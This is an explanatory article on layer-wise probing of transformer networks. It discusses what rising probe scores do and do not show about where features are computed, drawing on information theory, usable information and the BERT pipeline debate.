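# Layer-wise Probing of Transformers: What a Rising Probe Score Shows About Where a Feature Is Built

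## What a layer-wise probe measures

Layer-wise probing is a way to study what information a trained neural network holds at each layer. A researcher chooses a property of the input, such as the grammatical role of a word or the distance to a surface in a photograph, and trains a small model, the *probe*, to predict that property from the network's internal states. Each layer gets its own probe, and the plot of the probes' scores on held-out data against depth is the *probe curve*. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear form of the method for image classifiers and compared the probes to thermometers measuring temperature in many places at once. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the error of their probes fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 after the last block, with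 almost no increases along the way.

Probe curves for transformers often rise too, at least through some of the layers. Researchers commonly take the rise as a sign that the network builds the property step by step. Whether the curve supports that conclusion depends on how a transformer stores and moves information, and on what the probe reads.

### The network under the probe

A transformer works on a sequence of vectors, one for each position in the input. The starting vectors are layer 0. With text, the positions are tokens (words or pieces of words), and a learned table supplies each token's starting vector. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2020) applied the same architecture to images. Its Vision Transformer cuts an image into square patches, lists each patch's pixel values, and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a vector. It then adds a position embedding,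 a learned vector for the patch's location, to produce the starting vector. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and the base-size model represents each patch with 768 numbers.

A stack of identical-looking layers follows, twelve of them in the base-size model. Each *transformer layer*, which many papers call a block, consists of an attention sub-layer and a feed-forward sub-layer. If h(l) stands for the vectors after layer l, and if one leaves out a rescaling step before each sub-layer, the layer computes

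a(l) = h(l−1) + Attention(h(l−1))

h(l) = a(l) + FeedForward(a(l))

An attention sub-layer moves information between positions, using several heads that run in parallel. For each receiving position, a head compares that position's vector with the vectors at other positions and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one. It multiplies every position's vector by a learned matrix, takes the weighted average of the results, multiplies that average by a second learned matrix, and adds the result to the receiving position's vector. A position can receive information from all the others in an encoder, such as the Vision Transformer, but only from itself and earlier positions in a decoder, such as a GPT-style language model. The feed-forward sub-layer applies two matrix multiplications, with a nonlinear function between them, to each position separately.

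Both sub-layers add to the running vector rather than replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the *residual stream* and point out that it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A probe on the residual stream after layer 8 therefore reads the combined output of layers 0 to 8, and its score alone cannot separate layer 8's contribution from what was already there.

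### Fitting one probe per layer

The researcher runs a labelled dataset through a frozen network, one whose weights no longer change, and saves the state after every layer. This is done partly to save time, because fitting a probe takes many passes over the data. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images a second through ResNet-50, but could read the saved states for 6,000 images a second from disk.

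Researchers must also choose a *readout*, the position, module or pooled average from which the probe takes its input. Their choices vary widely. Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, probed each of the 196 patches of a Vision Transformer separately. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) used the state of the final token of a query. Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, probed AION-1, a transformer trained on astronomical surveys. They averaged the states over all positions at each of 14 stages, which gave one vector of 768 numbers per galaxy at each stage. The stages were the token embedding, the outputs of the twelve blocks, and the encoder's final normalised output.

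A probe can also read a component inside the layer, and the choice of component affects the score. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, fitted more than 144,000 linear probes to eight internal outputs of each layer. Across 270 pairings of a vision model with a dataset, the best probe used the activations inside the feed-forward sub-layer in 64.8% of cases and the residual stream after the layer in only 5.9%. A probe curve therefore depends on which component is probed as well as on the layer. Below, probes read the residual stream after the whole layer unless the text names another component.

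The researcher then fits one probe per layer, each with its own weights. For a property with a fixed set of classes, the usual probe is a linear classifier:

p = softmax(W h + b)

Here h is the saved state and W holds one row of weights per class, so that W h + b gives one number per class. The softmax function turns those numbers into probabilities that sum to one. Fitting means choosing W and b to minimise the average of −log p(correct class) over the training examples. For a quantity on a scale, such as a distance or a count, a common choice is ridge regression, which predicts

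ŷ = w·h + b

and picks w and b to minimise

Σ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, which keeps a probe with hundreds of inputs from fitting chance patterns in a small training set. The researcher sets the strength of this penalty, λ. Both probes are much smaller than the network. Sanghavi's linear probe for distance has 769 parameters, while the model it is applied to has 86 million.

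Researchers score each probe on examples they did not use to fit it. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, fitted their probes on 54,204 galaxies and scored them on another 13,551. The curve plots these scores by layer, and the *gain* at a layer is its score minus the previous layer's. Some papers plot the gains directly, as *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* does. Gains can be negative, since accuracies in that study typically peaked at intermediate layers and then declined.

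### What the score means

Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the classifier gets right, and it means little unless compared with the accuracy of guessing. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) sorted texts into six equally common levels of cognitive demand, so guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. The probes scored far above that at the earliest layers, which the study attributes to words that signal the level.

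For quantities on a scale, the standard score is R-squared:

R² = 1 − Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the mean of the true values. Suppose the distances in a test set have a variance of 4 square metres and the probe's average squared error is 1 square metre. Then R² is 0.75. A perfect probe scores 1, one that always predicts the mean scores 0, and a worse one goes below zero. Because the denominator depends on the test data, the same R² can mean different things in different places. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained small transformers to pool the results of several studies, a task in which the best achievable score is known exactly. When the test data changed, a probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best score that anyone could have obtained from the full input fell as well, from 0.82 to 0.47. The points on a single probe curve share one test set, so this problem does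 more harm to comparisons between properties or datasets than to comparisons between layers.

The score at layer 0 is a first reference point. No attention or feed-forward sub-layer has acted yet, so whatever the probe can predict there comes from the input vectors and the readout. Researchers commonly subtract a baseline of this kind from the score of the representation under study, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) call "baselined probing" in *Conditional probing*. The subtraction can leave very little of a high score. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026), ridge probes read the number of entities in a prompt from the language model Qwen3-8B with an R² of 0.997 at the best layer, but R² was already 0.977 at the lowest layer on the curve, a difference of 0.020. On the easy examples alone, the figures were 0.949 and 0.664, which leaves a much larger gain, 0.285, to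 attribute to the network.

Layer 0 is one of several possible baselines. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, lists others, including the most frequent label and an *untrained control*, which is the same architecture with random weights. A property is therefore *decodable* from a layer when a stated family of probes can predict it from that layer with a score above a stated baseline.

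### Local and non-local quantities

A *non-local quantity* can only be computed from more than one input position. Sums and parities over a list are non-local, as is most of syntax, whereas the number of letters in a token and the average brightness of an image patch each need only one position. In a dependency parse, every word except the root attaches to another word, its head. In "the old dog slept", the head of "old" is "dog" and the head of "dog" is "slept", so the head of the head of "old" is "slept", which cannot be determined from the token "old" alone. In images, the distance to a surface is non-local. A patch of plain grey wall looks much the same at two metres and at five, so a viewer judges its distance from converging lines, the objects that cover parts of it and the apparent size of the furniture.

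Sanghavi probed a Vision Transformer for distance and for whether a patch contains an object boundary. The study treats boundaries as local, although strictly they also depend on neighbouring patches. Boundary detection was best at layer 5, while the error for distance was lowest at layer 8, at 0.875 metres. Sanghavi interprets this three-layer gap as the number of extra layers of communication between patches that the model needs for global layout. The results support that interpretation only weakly, because the distance error at layer 5 was also reported as 0.875 metres, so the difference between the two layers is too small to show at the reported precision.

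At layer 0, the vector at each position reflects only its own token or patch and its position. Feed-forward sub-layers process each position separately. If a probe on one position can later read a quantity that depends on many positions, and no local cue reveals that quantity, some attention sub-layer must have gathered the inputs. It seems natural to suppose that the probe's score rises across layers as this gathering happens. *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (2026) found that R² for scene depth rose consistently through the 24 layers of DINOv3-Large, a vision model, and concluded that deeper layers hold "richer and more explicit 3D information".

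An older example from text is *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax* (Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer, 2018), which probed recurrent networks for the phrases one, two and three levels above each word in the parse tree. It found that depth in the tree corresponded to depth in the network. A recent example, *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026), uses an artificial grammar. The best possible procedure for predicting the last word of its sentences first identifies the hidden symbols behind short stretches of text, then combines them into larger ones, and finally works back down to the missing word. Parley's probes located the most abstract symbols in the middle layers of a transformer, with the later layers refining the prediction. This order suggests that the transformer follows the procedure, but a network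 that works differently could also produce it.

The argument firmly supports the conclusion that attention gathered the inputs at or below the layer where the probe succeeds, but it does not show which layer did so or that the model built up partial results. In a convolutional network, each layer takes input from only a small neighbourhood, so information from distant parts of an image can be combined only after several layers. One attention sub-layer in an encoder spans the whole input, so it could average a list of numbers in a single step. Later layers could then merely enlarge that average relative to everything else in the stream, and the probe score would still rise because the average would be easier to read. The conclusion about attention is weaker with a pooled readout, because averaging over positions also gathers the inputs. If each position encodes its own number linearly, a probe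 on the average can read the mean of the list at layer 0.

### Four claims and a definition

A rising curve tends to run together four claims about a property and a layer l:

1. **Decodable.** A stated family of probes can read the property after layer l, above a stated baseline.
2. **More decodable than before.** The probe score after layer l is higher than after layer l−1.
3. **Computed here.** Layer l worked out the property from an earlier partial result.
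4. **Used later.** Layers after l draw on the encoded property, so that changing it changes the later computation or the output in the way the property predicts. This is *causal use*.

The scores bear directly on the first two, subject to sampling error and the choice of probe. They do not show that layer l computed anything. Suppose an early layer computes a sum at one position and the attention heads of layer 9 copy the result to another. A probe on the second position will show a large gain at layer 9, even though that layer only copied the value. The scores also do not show that the network uses the property. Belinkov attributes this to the method, because the probe is trained after the network is complete and without regard to the network's task. A low score does not show that the property is unused either, since later layers may rely on it in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

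*Stepwise construction* is a stronger claim still, because it concerns a whole chain of layers. A suitable formal picture comes from *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), which represents an algorithm as a graph whose inner nodes hold intermediate variables, each computed from nodes before it. In those terms, a network constructs a target y stepwise if there are intermediate results q₁, q₂, …, qₖ, the last of them equal to y, and layers l₁ < l₂ < … < lₖ, such that:

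- the states after layer lᵢ encode qᵢ, where qᵢ may be one value or several values at different positions;
- the layers after lᵢ₋₁, up to and including lᵢ, compute qᵢ from qᵢ₋₁, together with any further input x they need, by some function qᵢ = fᵢ(qᵢ₋₁, x) that does more than copy or rescale;
- replacing the encoded qᵢ₋₁ with another value q′, and leaving the rest of the state alone, changes the next result to fᵢ(q′, x), and the change carries through to y.

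The last condition distinguishes a chain of computation from values that merely become readable in the order such a chain would produce. Researchers test it by intervening on the network, often with activation patching, which replaces a state in one run with the state from another. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) calls this technique interchange intervention. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, counts it as evidence for a proposed algorithm when an intervention on the network gives the same output as the corresponding change to the algorithm.

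An arithmetic task from *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) illustrates the condition. A small transformer receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and must return the digit at that position when N is written in base B. One way to find it is to compute B^D, divide N by the result, round down, and take the remainder after division by B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the intermediate results are 16, 15.94 and 15, and the answer is 15. Suppose an experimenter changes only the encoded value of B^D, from 16 to 10. A network that follows these steps should now encode a quotient of 25.5, round it down to 25, and answer 9. If it still answers 15, its answer did not depend on the changed value, even if a probe could read that value accurately.

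## Why a probe score can rise when the network adds no information

A layer cannot add information about a property to the states of all positions taken together. It can move information between positions, change its form or lose it. A probe score can rise when the information has only moved or changed form, so a rising curve does not by itself show that each layer adds information.

### The data processing inequality

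Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The *entropy* of a property Y,

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

is one bit for a yes-or-no property whose two answers are equally likely. The *mutual information* between Y and a variable R is the amount by which knowing R reduces that uncertainty on average:

I(R; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

The *data processing inequality* states that for any variable Z computed from R alone, I(Z; Y) ≤ I(R; Y). Processing R can preserve or reduce the information it carries about Y, but cannot increase it.

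In a frozen transformer, the input X determines h(0), the starting vectors at all positions, and each layer computes its states from those of the layer before. The inequality therefore applies at every step up to the last layer L:

I(h(L); Y) ≤ … ≤ I(h(1); Y) ≤ I(h(0); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

This holds even for a network that has learned facts. A language model can answer "Paris" to a question about the capital of France, although the word does not appear in the question, because its weights store the link between the two. Mutual information is defined for an observer who already knows exactly how X and Y are related, and that observer can identify the capital from the word "France" alone.

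Alain and Bengio began from the same inequality. Whether a photograph contains a lion is at most one bit of information, and the pixels already contain it. They illustrated this with a lion shown as a picture and as a page of hexadecimal digits. The digits contain more information, but a reader can recognize the lion quickly only from the picture.

R² has a similar limit. Garg proves that no predictor using only a hidden state can score higher than the best possible prediction from the full input. If a probe scores below this limit, as Garg's did, the hidden state has either lost some of the information or holds it in a form that the probe cannot extract.

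### Whole sequences and single positions

Many probes read only one position, where the chain of inequalities does not hold. Attention brings in information from other positions, so the vector at one position can contain more information about Y than it did one layer earlier, though never more than the whole input does. A pooled average can also gain information from one layer to the next, because it is not a function of the previous layer's average.

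Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) observed such a gain in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*. They trained transformers of the same design on several tasks and estimated how much information the vector at each position held about its own input token. In a model trained to fill in masked words, the estimate fell through the lower layers and rose again in the top two. They point out that a layer as a whole cannot regain information that an earlier layer lost, and infer that the recovered information came from other tokens. The way they made the calculation feasible could also explain the rise. They sorted the vectors into 10,000 clusters and used the cluster's label in place of the vector, so a token's identity could have stayed in the vector throughout but stopped determining the cluster for a few layers.

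In decoder-only language models, a common type of transformer, the vector at a single position can hold all the information in the prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token. The proof uses the fact that these vectors are real-analytic functions of the weights, which means they vary smoothly in a strict sense. For any two different prompts, the weights that give both the same vector are therefore either all possible weights or a set of zero volume. The first case is impossible because the weights can be chosen so that an attention head attends to the first token where the prompts differ, which gives them different vectors. Random initialisation almost surely misses a set of zero volume, and gradient descent does not lead into it. Billions of comparisons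 on six language models found no two prompts with the same vector.

The last token's vector therefore carries as much mutual information about any property of the prompt as the prompt itself. Because the proof needs only one attention head, the same should hold after the first layer. That layer would then take the last position from holding one token to identifying the whole prompt. If so, a probe curve that keeps climbing for ten more layers must reflect something other than mutual information. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic and does not cover encoders such as the Vision Transformer. It also allows the vectors for different prompts to differ by far too little for a practical probe to use. Nikolaou and colleagues could reconstruct prompts efficiently from the vectors at all positions, but left an efficient method for the last vector alone to future work.

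### An example with two bits

Let a and b be independent random bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let y be their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. Neither bit alone carries any information about y, but the pair determines y and so carries one bit of information about it.

No linear threshold can compute y from a and b. Suppose one predicted 1 whenever w₁a + w₂b + c is positive. To be right on all four inputs, it would need c < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c < 0 for the matching pairs, and w₁ + c > 0 and w₂ + c > 0 for the differing pairs. Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c < 0, but adding the last two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0, a contradiction. A threshold can get at most three of the four inputs right, or 75%, for instance by predicting 1 unless both bits are 0.

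Logistic regression does worse, because it minimises the average of −log p(correct class) rather than the number of errors. When all its weights are zero, it gives each class a probability of one half. The slope of the loss there is zero in every direction, and since the loss is convex, no other weights do better. The fitted probe therefore performs at chance.

Now suppose a layer adds the product ab as a third coordinate. A feed-forward sub-layer can do this with one unit that adds the bits, subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with 0. Since

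y = a + b − 2ab

a linear probe on the three coordinates is right every time. The product is a function of a and b, so the information about y is still one bit.

The same example can distinguish moving information from changing its form. Suppose a transformer has a at its first position and b at its second, and we probe the second position. The attention sub-layer copies a to that position, and the feed-forward sub-layer then adds the product of a and b. The table also includes a quadratic probe, which can multiply coordinates.

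| State at the second position | Mutual information with y | Linear probe accuracy | Quadratic probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| b (layer 0) | 0 bits | 50% | 50% |
| a, b (after attention) | 1 bit | 50% | 100% |
| a, b, ab (after feed-forward) | 1 bit | 100% | 100% |

The linear probe's score doubles at the feed-forward sub-layer, even though that sub-layer adds no information. The attention sub-layer has already brought in all the information by then, without changing the score.

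Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, tested an XOR of this kind on Gemma 3 1B, a small language model. Each prompt had a positive or negative adjective, with or without a negation, so "not terrible" counted as positive. A linear probe on activations averaged over all positions scored 0.500 at layer 0, then 0.59, 0.64, 0.56, 0.73, 0.88, 0.97 and 0.98 over layers 1 to 7, and reached 1.000 at layer 8. With 64 held-out prompts, the dip from 0.64 to 0.56 amounts to about five prompts, but the overall climb is clear. The averaged embeddings at layer 0 already contained both the adjective and the negation, so the climb reflects a change in the form of that information. A probe for plain sentiment, which depends on the adjective alone, scored 1.000 from layer 0.

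A step that discards information can make a property easier for a linear probe to read. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) analyses a one-layer transformer that receives a subject followed by a correct or incorrect attribute. With the idealised set of weights it studies, some terms in the vector shrink or cancel when the attribute is correct, so true statements produce shorter vectors than false ones. The model then normalises each vector by dividing it by its length. The paper proves that a linear probe can separate true from false in the output at the attribute token with this step, but not without it. Division removes the difference in length, but it enlarges the remaining components more in the shorter vectors, and a linear probe can read that difference. The proof covers only these weights, though the trained model had a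 similar structure.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that does register these changes of form. They replaced the all-knowing observer with one who may use only a chosen family V of predictors:

H_V(Y | R) = inf over f in V of E[ −log₂ f[R](Y) ]

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

Here f[R](Y) is the probability that predictor f assigns to the correct value of Y given R, E is the average over the data, and inf is the lowest average that the family can reach or approach. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that receive no input. The difference, I_V, is the *usable information* about Y in R, also called V-information.

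If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains linear predictions with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, usable information equals R² times the variance of Y, up to the choice of units. For linear classifiers, Hewitt and colleagues showed that scoring a probe by its average −log p(correct class) estimates usable information. In the two-bit example, a linear probe has 0, 0 and 1 bits of usable information in the table's first, second and third rows. Accuracy tracks usable information less closely, since a threshold on the first two coordinates can reach 75% accuracy even though they contain no usable information for a linear classifier.

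Usable information can rise with depth because a layer may perform a step that the probe cannot. If a layer turns R into t(R), a probe f placed after it computes f(t(R)). If the probe family V already contains this combined function for every f, a probe placed before the layer could do just as well, so usable information cannot rise. A linear layer therefore never raises it for a linear probe on the same vectors, but a layer that multiplies two bits or applies normalisation can. Xu and colleagues give the example of decryption. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with the message's topic, but a language-processing program can use only the plain text.

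*Data Checklist* (2024) explains that processing creates no new information but can make existing information more usable. A rise in usable information therefore doesn't violate the data processing inequality, although it has been described that way. Usable information can also fall. In ELMo, a recurrent language model, Hewitt and colleagues found that a linear probe could extract 0.99 bits more about a word's grammatical relation to its head from the first contextual layer than from the input layer, but only 0.81 bits more from the second contextual layer.

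A rise in usable information for a linear probe on the whole state therefore shows, sampling error aside, that the layer performed a nonlinear step that made Y easier to read. If the probe reads only a single position, the layer may instead have moved information there from other positions. In either case, the rise does not show that the layer's operation was part of a calculation of Y.

The layer at which the curve rises also depends on V. In the two-bit example, a quadratic probe would place the gain at the attention sub-layer, and a linear probe would place it at the feed-forward sub-layer. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) propose choosing a family that has a limited number of adjustable weights and can produce the same set of scores after the vectors are shifted or transformed by an invertible linear map. The only such families consist of all polynomials up to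 some degree, which is 1 for linear probes and 2 for quadratic probes. The degree can matter in practice. On a task that required comparing tokens, for example, a simple quadratic probe beat a linear one by 16.8 to 20.0 points across several sizes of the Pythia language model, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100. Their criterion doesn't determine the degree, so a researcher still has to choose one and report it.

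### The dispute over what probing measures

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, drew a radical conclusion from the data processing inequality. They defined probing as the estimation of mutual information between a model's vectors and a linguistic label, such as a word's part of speech. They then assumed that BERT, a transformer encoder for text, never gives the same vector to two different tokens in context. Under that assumption some function, which they write BERT⁻¹, recovers the sentence S from its vectors. Applying the inequality to both directions gives, for any label T,

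I(S; T) ≥ I(BERT(S); T) ≥ I(BERT⁻¹(BERT(S)); T) = I(S; T)

so the vectors hold exactly as much information about T as the sentence does. The same would be true of any other model with unique vectors, and of every layer whose vectors are unique. A perfect probe would reveal how well sentences determine parts of speech, which is a fact about language, and nothing about BERT. They also argued that researchers should always use the best-performing probe, however large, because a probe's score gives only a lower bound on mutual information and a better probe tightens it.

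Pimentel and colleagues' own results fit this view poorly. They compared BERT with fastText, whose word vectors ignore context. In theory, BERT's vectors must hold at least as much information as a word's identity does. For parts of speech, however, BERT's estimate was higher in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. For the grammatical relation between two words, BERT's estimate was higher in all eleven, by at most 12%. Each estimate came from the best of 50 probes. They attributed the negative differences to the difficulty of learning the required functions from a finite training set. This amounts to conceding that even their large probes measured what a learner could extract. They closed by urging researchers to define and study *ease of extraction*, and mentioned the work of Xu and colleagues as a possible existing attempt to do so.

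Hewitt and colleagues accepted the theorem but rejected the definition, writing that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing". A code that gave every sentence its own arbitrary integer would have the same mutual information with any property as BERT does, yet nobody would find it as useful. In their view, BERT makes properties more accessible, and probing should measure that accessibility.

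In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) called the conclusion of the earlier paper they had co-written unintuitive. They proposed a measure based on a learner with prior beliefs and a limited number of labelled examples. Under this measure, processing can increase information, and an input can reduce it by misleading the learner. With very few examples, BERT's high-dimensional vectors made less information available than a simple categorical distribution did. As the number of examples grows, the measure converges to usable information for the learner's family of predictors.

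The theorem rules out a claim that is easy to make when writing about probe curves, that a later layer "contains more information" about the input than an earlier one. The curves are still meaningful under the reply, but every statement about them is relative to a family of probes, a readout and an amount of training data.

### Why probes for the training label improve with depth

The curves that made probing known came from networks probed for the same label they were trained to predict. In Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50 curve, the error fell from 0.94 after the first of the 16 blocks to 0.31, rising only once, from 0.76 to 0.77. Each probe read one average per channel, and the number of channels grew from 256 to 2,048, so later probes had more inputs, which could itself have favoured them. The extra inputs cannot explain most of the fall, though, because the error dropped from 0.77 to 0.51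 across six blocks with 1,024 channels each. Transformers whose layers all have the same width avoid this complication.

A probe score can rise with depth even in an untrained network. Alain and Bengio also probed a small, untrained convolutional network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The probe error fell from 8% to 2% as the digits passed through the random layers, and the largest improvement came at the first ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. Random nonlinear combinations of pixels evidently included some that a linear probe could use, much as the product ab helped in the two-bit example. The effect depends on the task. In Inception v3, a larger network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, every probe had an error of about 100% at the start of training, and the error began to fall smoothly with depth only as training progressed. The rise in untrained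 networks is a reason to also compare a trained transformer with an untrained one.

Probes can also identify layers that do nothing useful. Alain and Bengio built a network of 128 fully connected layers for MNIST, too deep to train in the ordinary way, and added a connection that bypassed the first half. The network then learned the task, but the probes showed that it was still not using the bypassed half.

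Alain and Bengio explain the steady improvement in trained networks through the loss. Training minimises the errors of a linear classifier that reads the last layer, so it directly favours weights that make the classes linearly separable there. The loss does not directly require separability at earlier layers, so they call it a by-product at those layers. They were surprised by how regularly separability increased and did not explain why.

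This explanation applies to the training label, not to arbitrary properties. An image classifier has no linear readout for the distance to a surface, so its training loss does not directly favor making distance linearly readable in the final layers. Distance may still become more readable if it helps predict the class or happens to correlate with it, but it may also become less readable. In the language models that Voita and colleagues trained to predict the next word, estimated information about the next word rose with depth, while estimated information about the current word fell.

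Image classifiers show a similar contrast. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) tested how well a linear decoder could reconstruct the patch of input that a convolutional layer had just processed. In seven of nine networks, including ResNet-50, R² fell from about 1.0 in the first layer with filters wider than one pixel to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last such layer. Much of the variation in R² came from how strongly each layer compressed its input. In ResNet-50, class labels became easier to read with depth, while a linear decoder could recover less of the input to later layers from their output.

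## Inferring an order of processing from probe curves: the case of BERT

When one property becomes readable at an earlier layer than another, it may seem that the network works it out earlier. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) made the best-known inference of this kind in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. Older software for natural language processing (NLP) often ran as a pipeline of separate programs, each able to use the output of the ones before it. One program labelled each word's part of speech, the next parsed the sentence, and later ones identified names, worked out who did what to whom, and matched pronouns to what they referred to. Tenney and colleagues concluded that BERT "represents the steps of the traditional NLP pipeline" and that the layers responsible for each step come in the expected order.

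### Eight tasks and two measures of depth

The evidence came from eight labelling tasks. In each task the probe receives one or two spans of text and predicts a label.

| Task | What the probe predicts |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech | The class of a single word, such as noun |
| Constituents | The type of phrase that a span forms, such as noun phrase |
| Dependencies | The grammatical relation between a word and its head |
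| Entities | The kind of thing a name refers to, such as an organisation |
| Semantic roles | The part a phrase plays in the event that a verb describes, such as agent |
| Coreference | Whether two spans refer to the same thing |
| Semantic proto-roles | Finer properties of a participant, such as whether it acted on purpose |
| Relations | How two nouns relate, such as cause and effect |

The probe's input is only the vectors of the tokens inside the spans, so information from the rest of the sentence can reach it only through BERT's attention. Tenney and colleagues kept BERT frozen and scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of true labels that the probe predicts. Their main results are for BERT-large, which has 24 layers.

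They did not simply fit one probe per layer, because information about a span may lie across several layers and BERT may discard some of it higher up. Instead, one probe per task read a weighted sum of all the layers:

hᵢ = γ Σ s(l) hᵢ(l), summed over l = 0, …, L

Here hᵢ(l) is the vector of token i after layer l, and γ is an overall scale. The *scalar mixing weights* s(l) are positive and sum to one, and training sets them together with the rest of the probe. The *centre of gravity* is the average layer number under these weights:

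centre of gravity = Σ l · s(l), summed over l = 0, …, L

A high value means that the probe draws mostly on upper layers. But the weights only roughly indicate where information lies, because neighbouring layers of the residual stream hold much of the same content, and a probe can shift weight between them with little effect on its performance.

The other measure uses a series of cumulative probes. The probe P(l) reads a weighted sum of layers 0 to l only, so each probe has access to one more layer than the last. The *difference score* is the improvement that comes with the extra layer:

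Δ(l) = Score(P(l)) − Score(P(l−1))

The *expected layer* averages the layer numbers, using the difference scores as weights:

expected layer = Σ l · Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l), both summed over l = 1, …, L

If the score were plain accuracy and every example stayed correct once a probe got it right, the expected layer would be the average layer at which examples become solvable, excluding those already solved at layer 0 and those that no probe solves. Tenney and colleagues call the measure approximate, since F1 is not an average over examples. Scores can also fall when a probe gains a layer. Theirs fell in the last one or two layers, which they attributed to overfitting. Even a small fall near the top can distort the expected layer badly. If a task gains 0.10 at layer 5 and loses 0.02 at layer 24, its expected layer is (5 × 0.10 − 24 × 0.02) / 0.08 = 0.25, which is below the first layer.

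### The reported order and its exceptions

Tenney and colleagues report the same order on both measures: parts of speech, constituents, dependencies, semantic roles, coreference. Their summary also places entities between parsing and semantic roles. They found the same general order in the 12-layer BERT-base. Semantic proto-roles and relations had no clear place in the order, because their mixing weights were nearly even across the layers and their scores kept improving through almost every layer.

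For many tasks, the difference scores were largest in layers 1 to 7, but the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shallow statistics, which are enough to guess many labels, and say that only the hard cases need more layers. In the data they used to study single sentences, the probe already predicted 89% of part-of-speech labels correctly at layer 0, so an expected layer for that task would describe at most the other 11%.

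De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, found roughly the same order in a Dutch BERT and in multilingual BERT, using four tasks. Within the part-of-speech task, probe scores for nouns were high early, scores for verbs kept improving for more layers, and scores for adjectives and adverbs fell in the upper layers. A single depth for "parts of speech" therefore averages over curves with quite different shapes. De Vries and colleagues add that a centre measure matches the peak of the weights only if the weights are roughly normally distributed.

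The pipeline order can also reverse within a sentence. Tenney and colleagues tracked the cumulative probes' predictions through the layers of BERT-base for selected ambiguous sentences. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the entity probe first labelled Toronto as a place. The semantic-role probe then labelled it as the thing being smoked, and only afterwards did the entity label change to an organisation, the sports team. In another sentence, the probes first labelled "today", which was part of a programme's name, as a date and a common noun. By layer 4 the entity probe had identified a title, and the predictions for phrase type and part of speech changed after that.

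In a third case, a sentence about the television network China Today, the probes again first labelled "today" as a date. They later revised the part of speech, then the entity, then the semantic role, which is the usual order. Tenney and colleagues therefore claim only that the pipeline order holds on average, and say BERT can use high-level information in low-level decisions. They call the work exploratory and warn that finding a pattern with a probe "does not tell us how it is used".

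### Order, location and dependence

Calling BERT a pipeline can mean several things. It may mean only that some properties become readable earlier on average than others, a claim about *order*. It may also mean that each task has its own group of layers, a claim about *location*. Or it may mean that BERT builds its results step by step, so that later results *depend* on earlier ones, as in the old software, where each stage worked on the output of earlier stages.

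The poster for *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* raises the question of whether BERT's layers "make sequential decisions". If this means that later decisions depend on earlier ones, probe curves cannot answer it, because only an intervention can test dependence. A network that computed coreference directly from the words, without using the parts of speech it had made readable earlier, could have the same curves as a true pipeline. An order could arise without dependence because some tasks need less context than others.

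In the sentence about Toronto, the entity label changed after the role label became clear, and Tenney and colleagues read this as one decision informing the other. But they trained the two probes separately, and both may have responded to the same cue, such as the word "playoffs", with the entity probe needing more layers to detect it.

The comparison of model sizes also fits poorly with a fixed series of steps. Tenney and colleagues found that tasks sat at about the same *relative* depth in the 12-layer and 24-layer models, which they call a stretching effect. If parsing took a set number of layers, it should finish at about the same layer number in both. The larger model appears to spread a similar progression over twice as many layers. It might process each stage more thoroughly, so this result casts doubt on a fixed series of steps but doesn't rule it out.

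### Depth and spread

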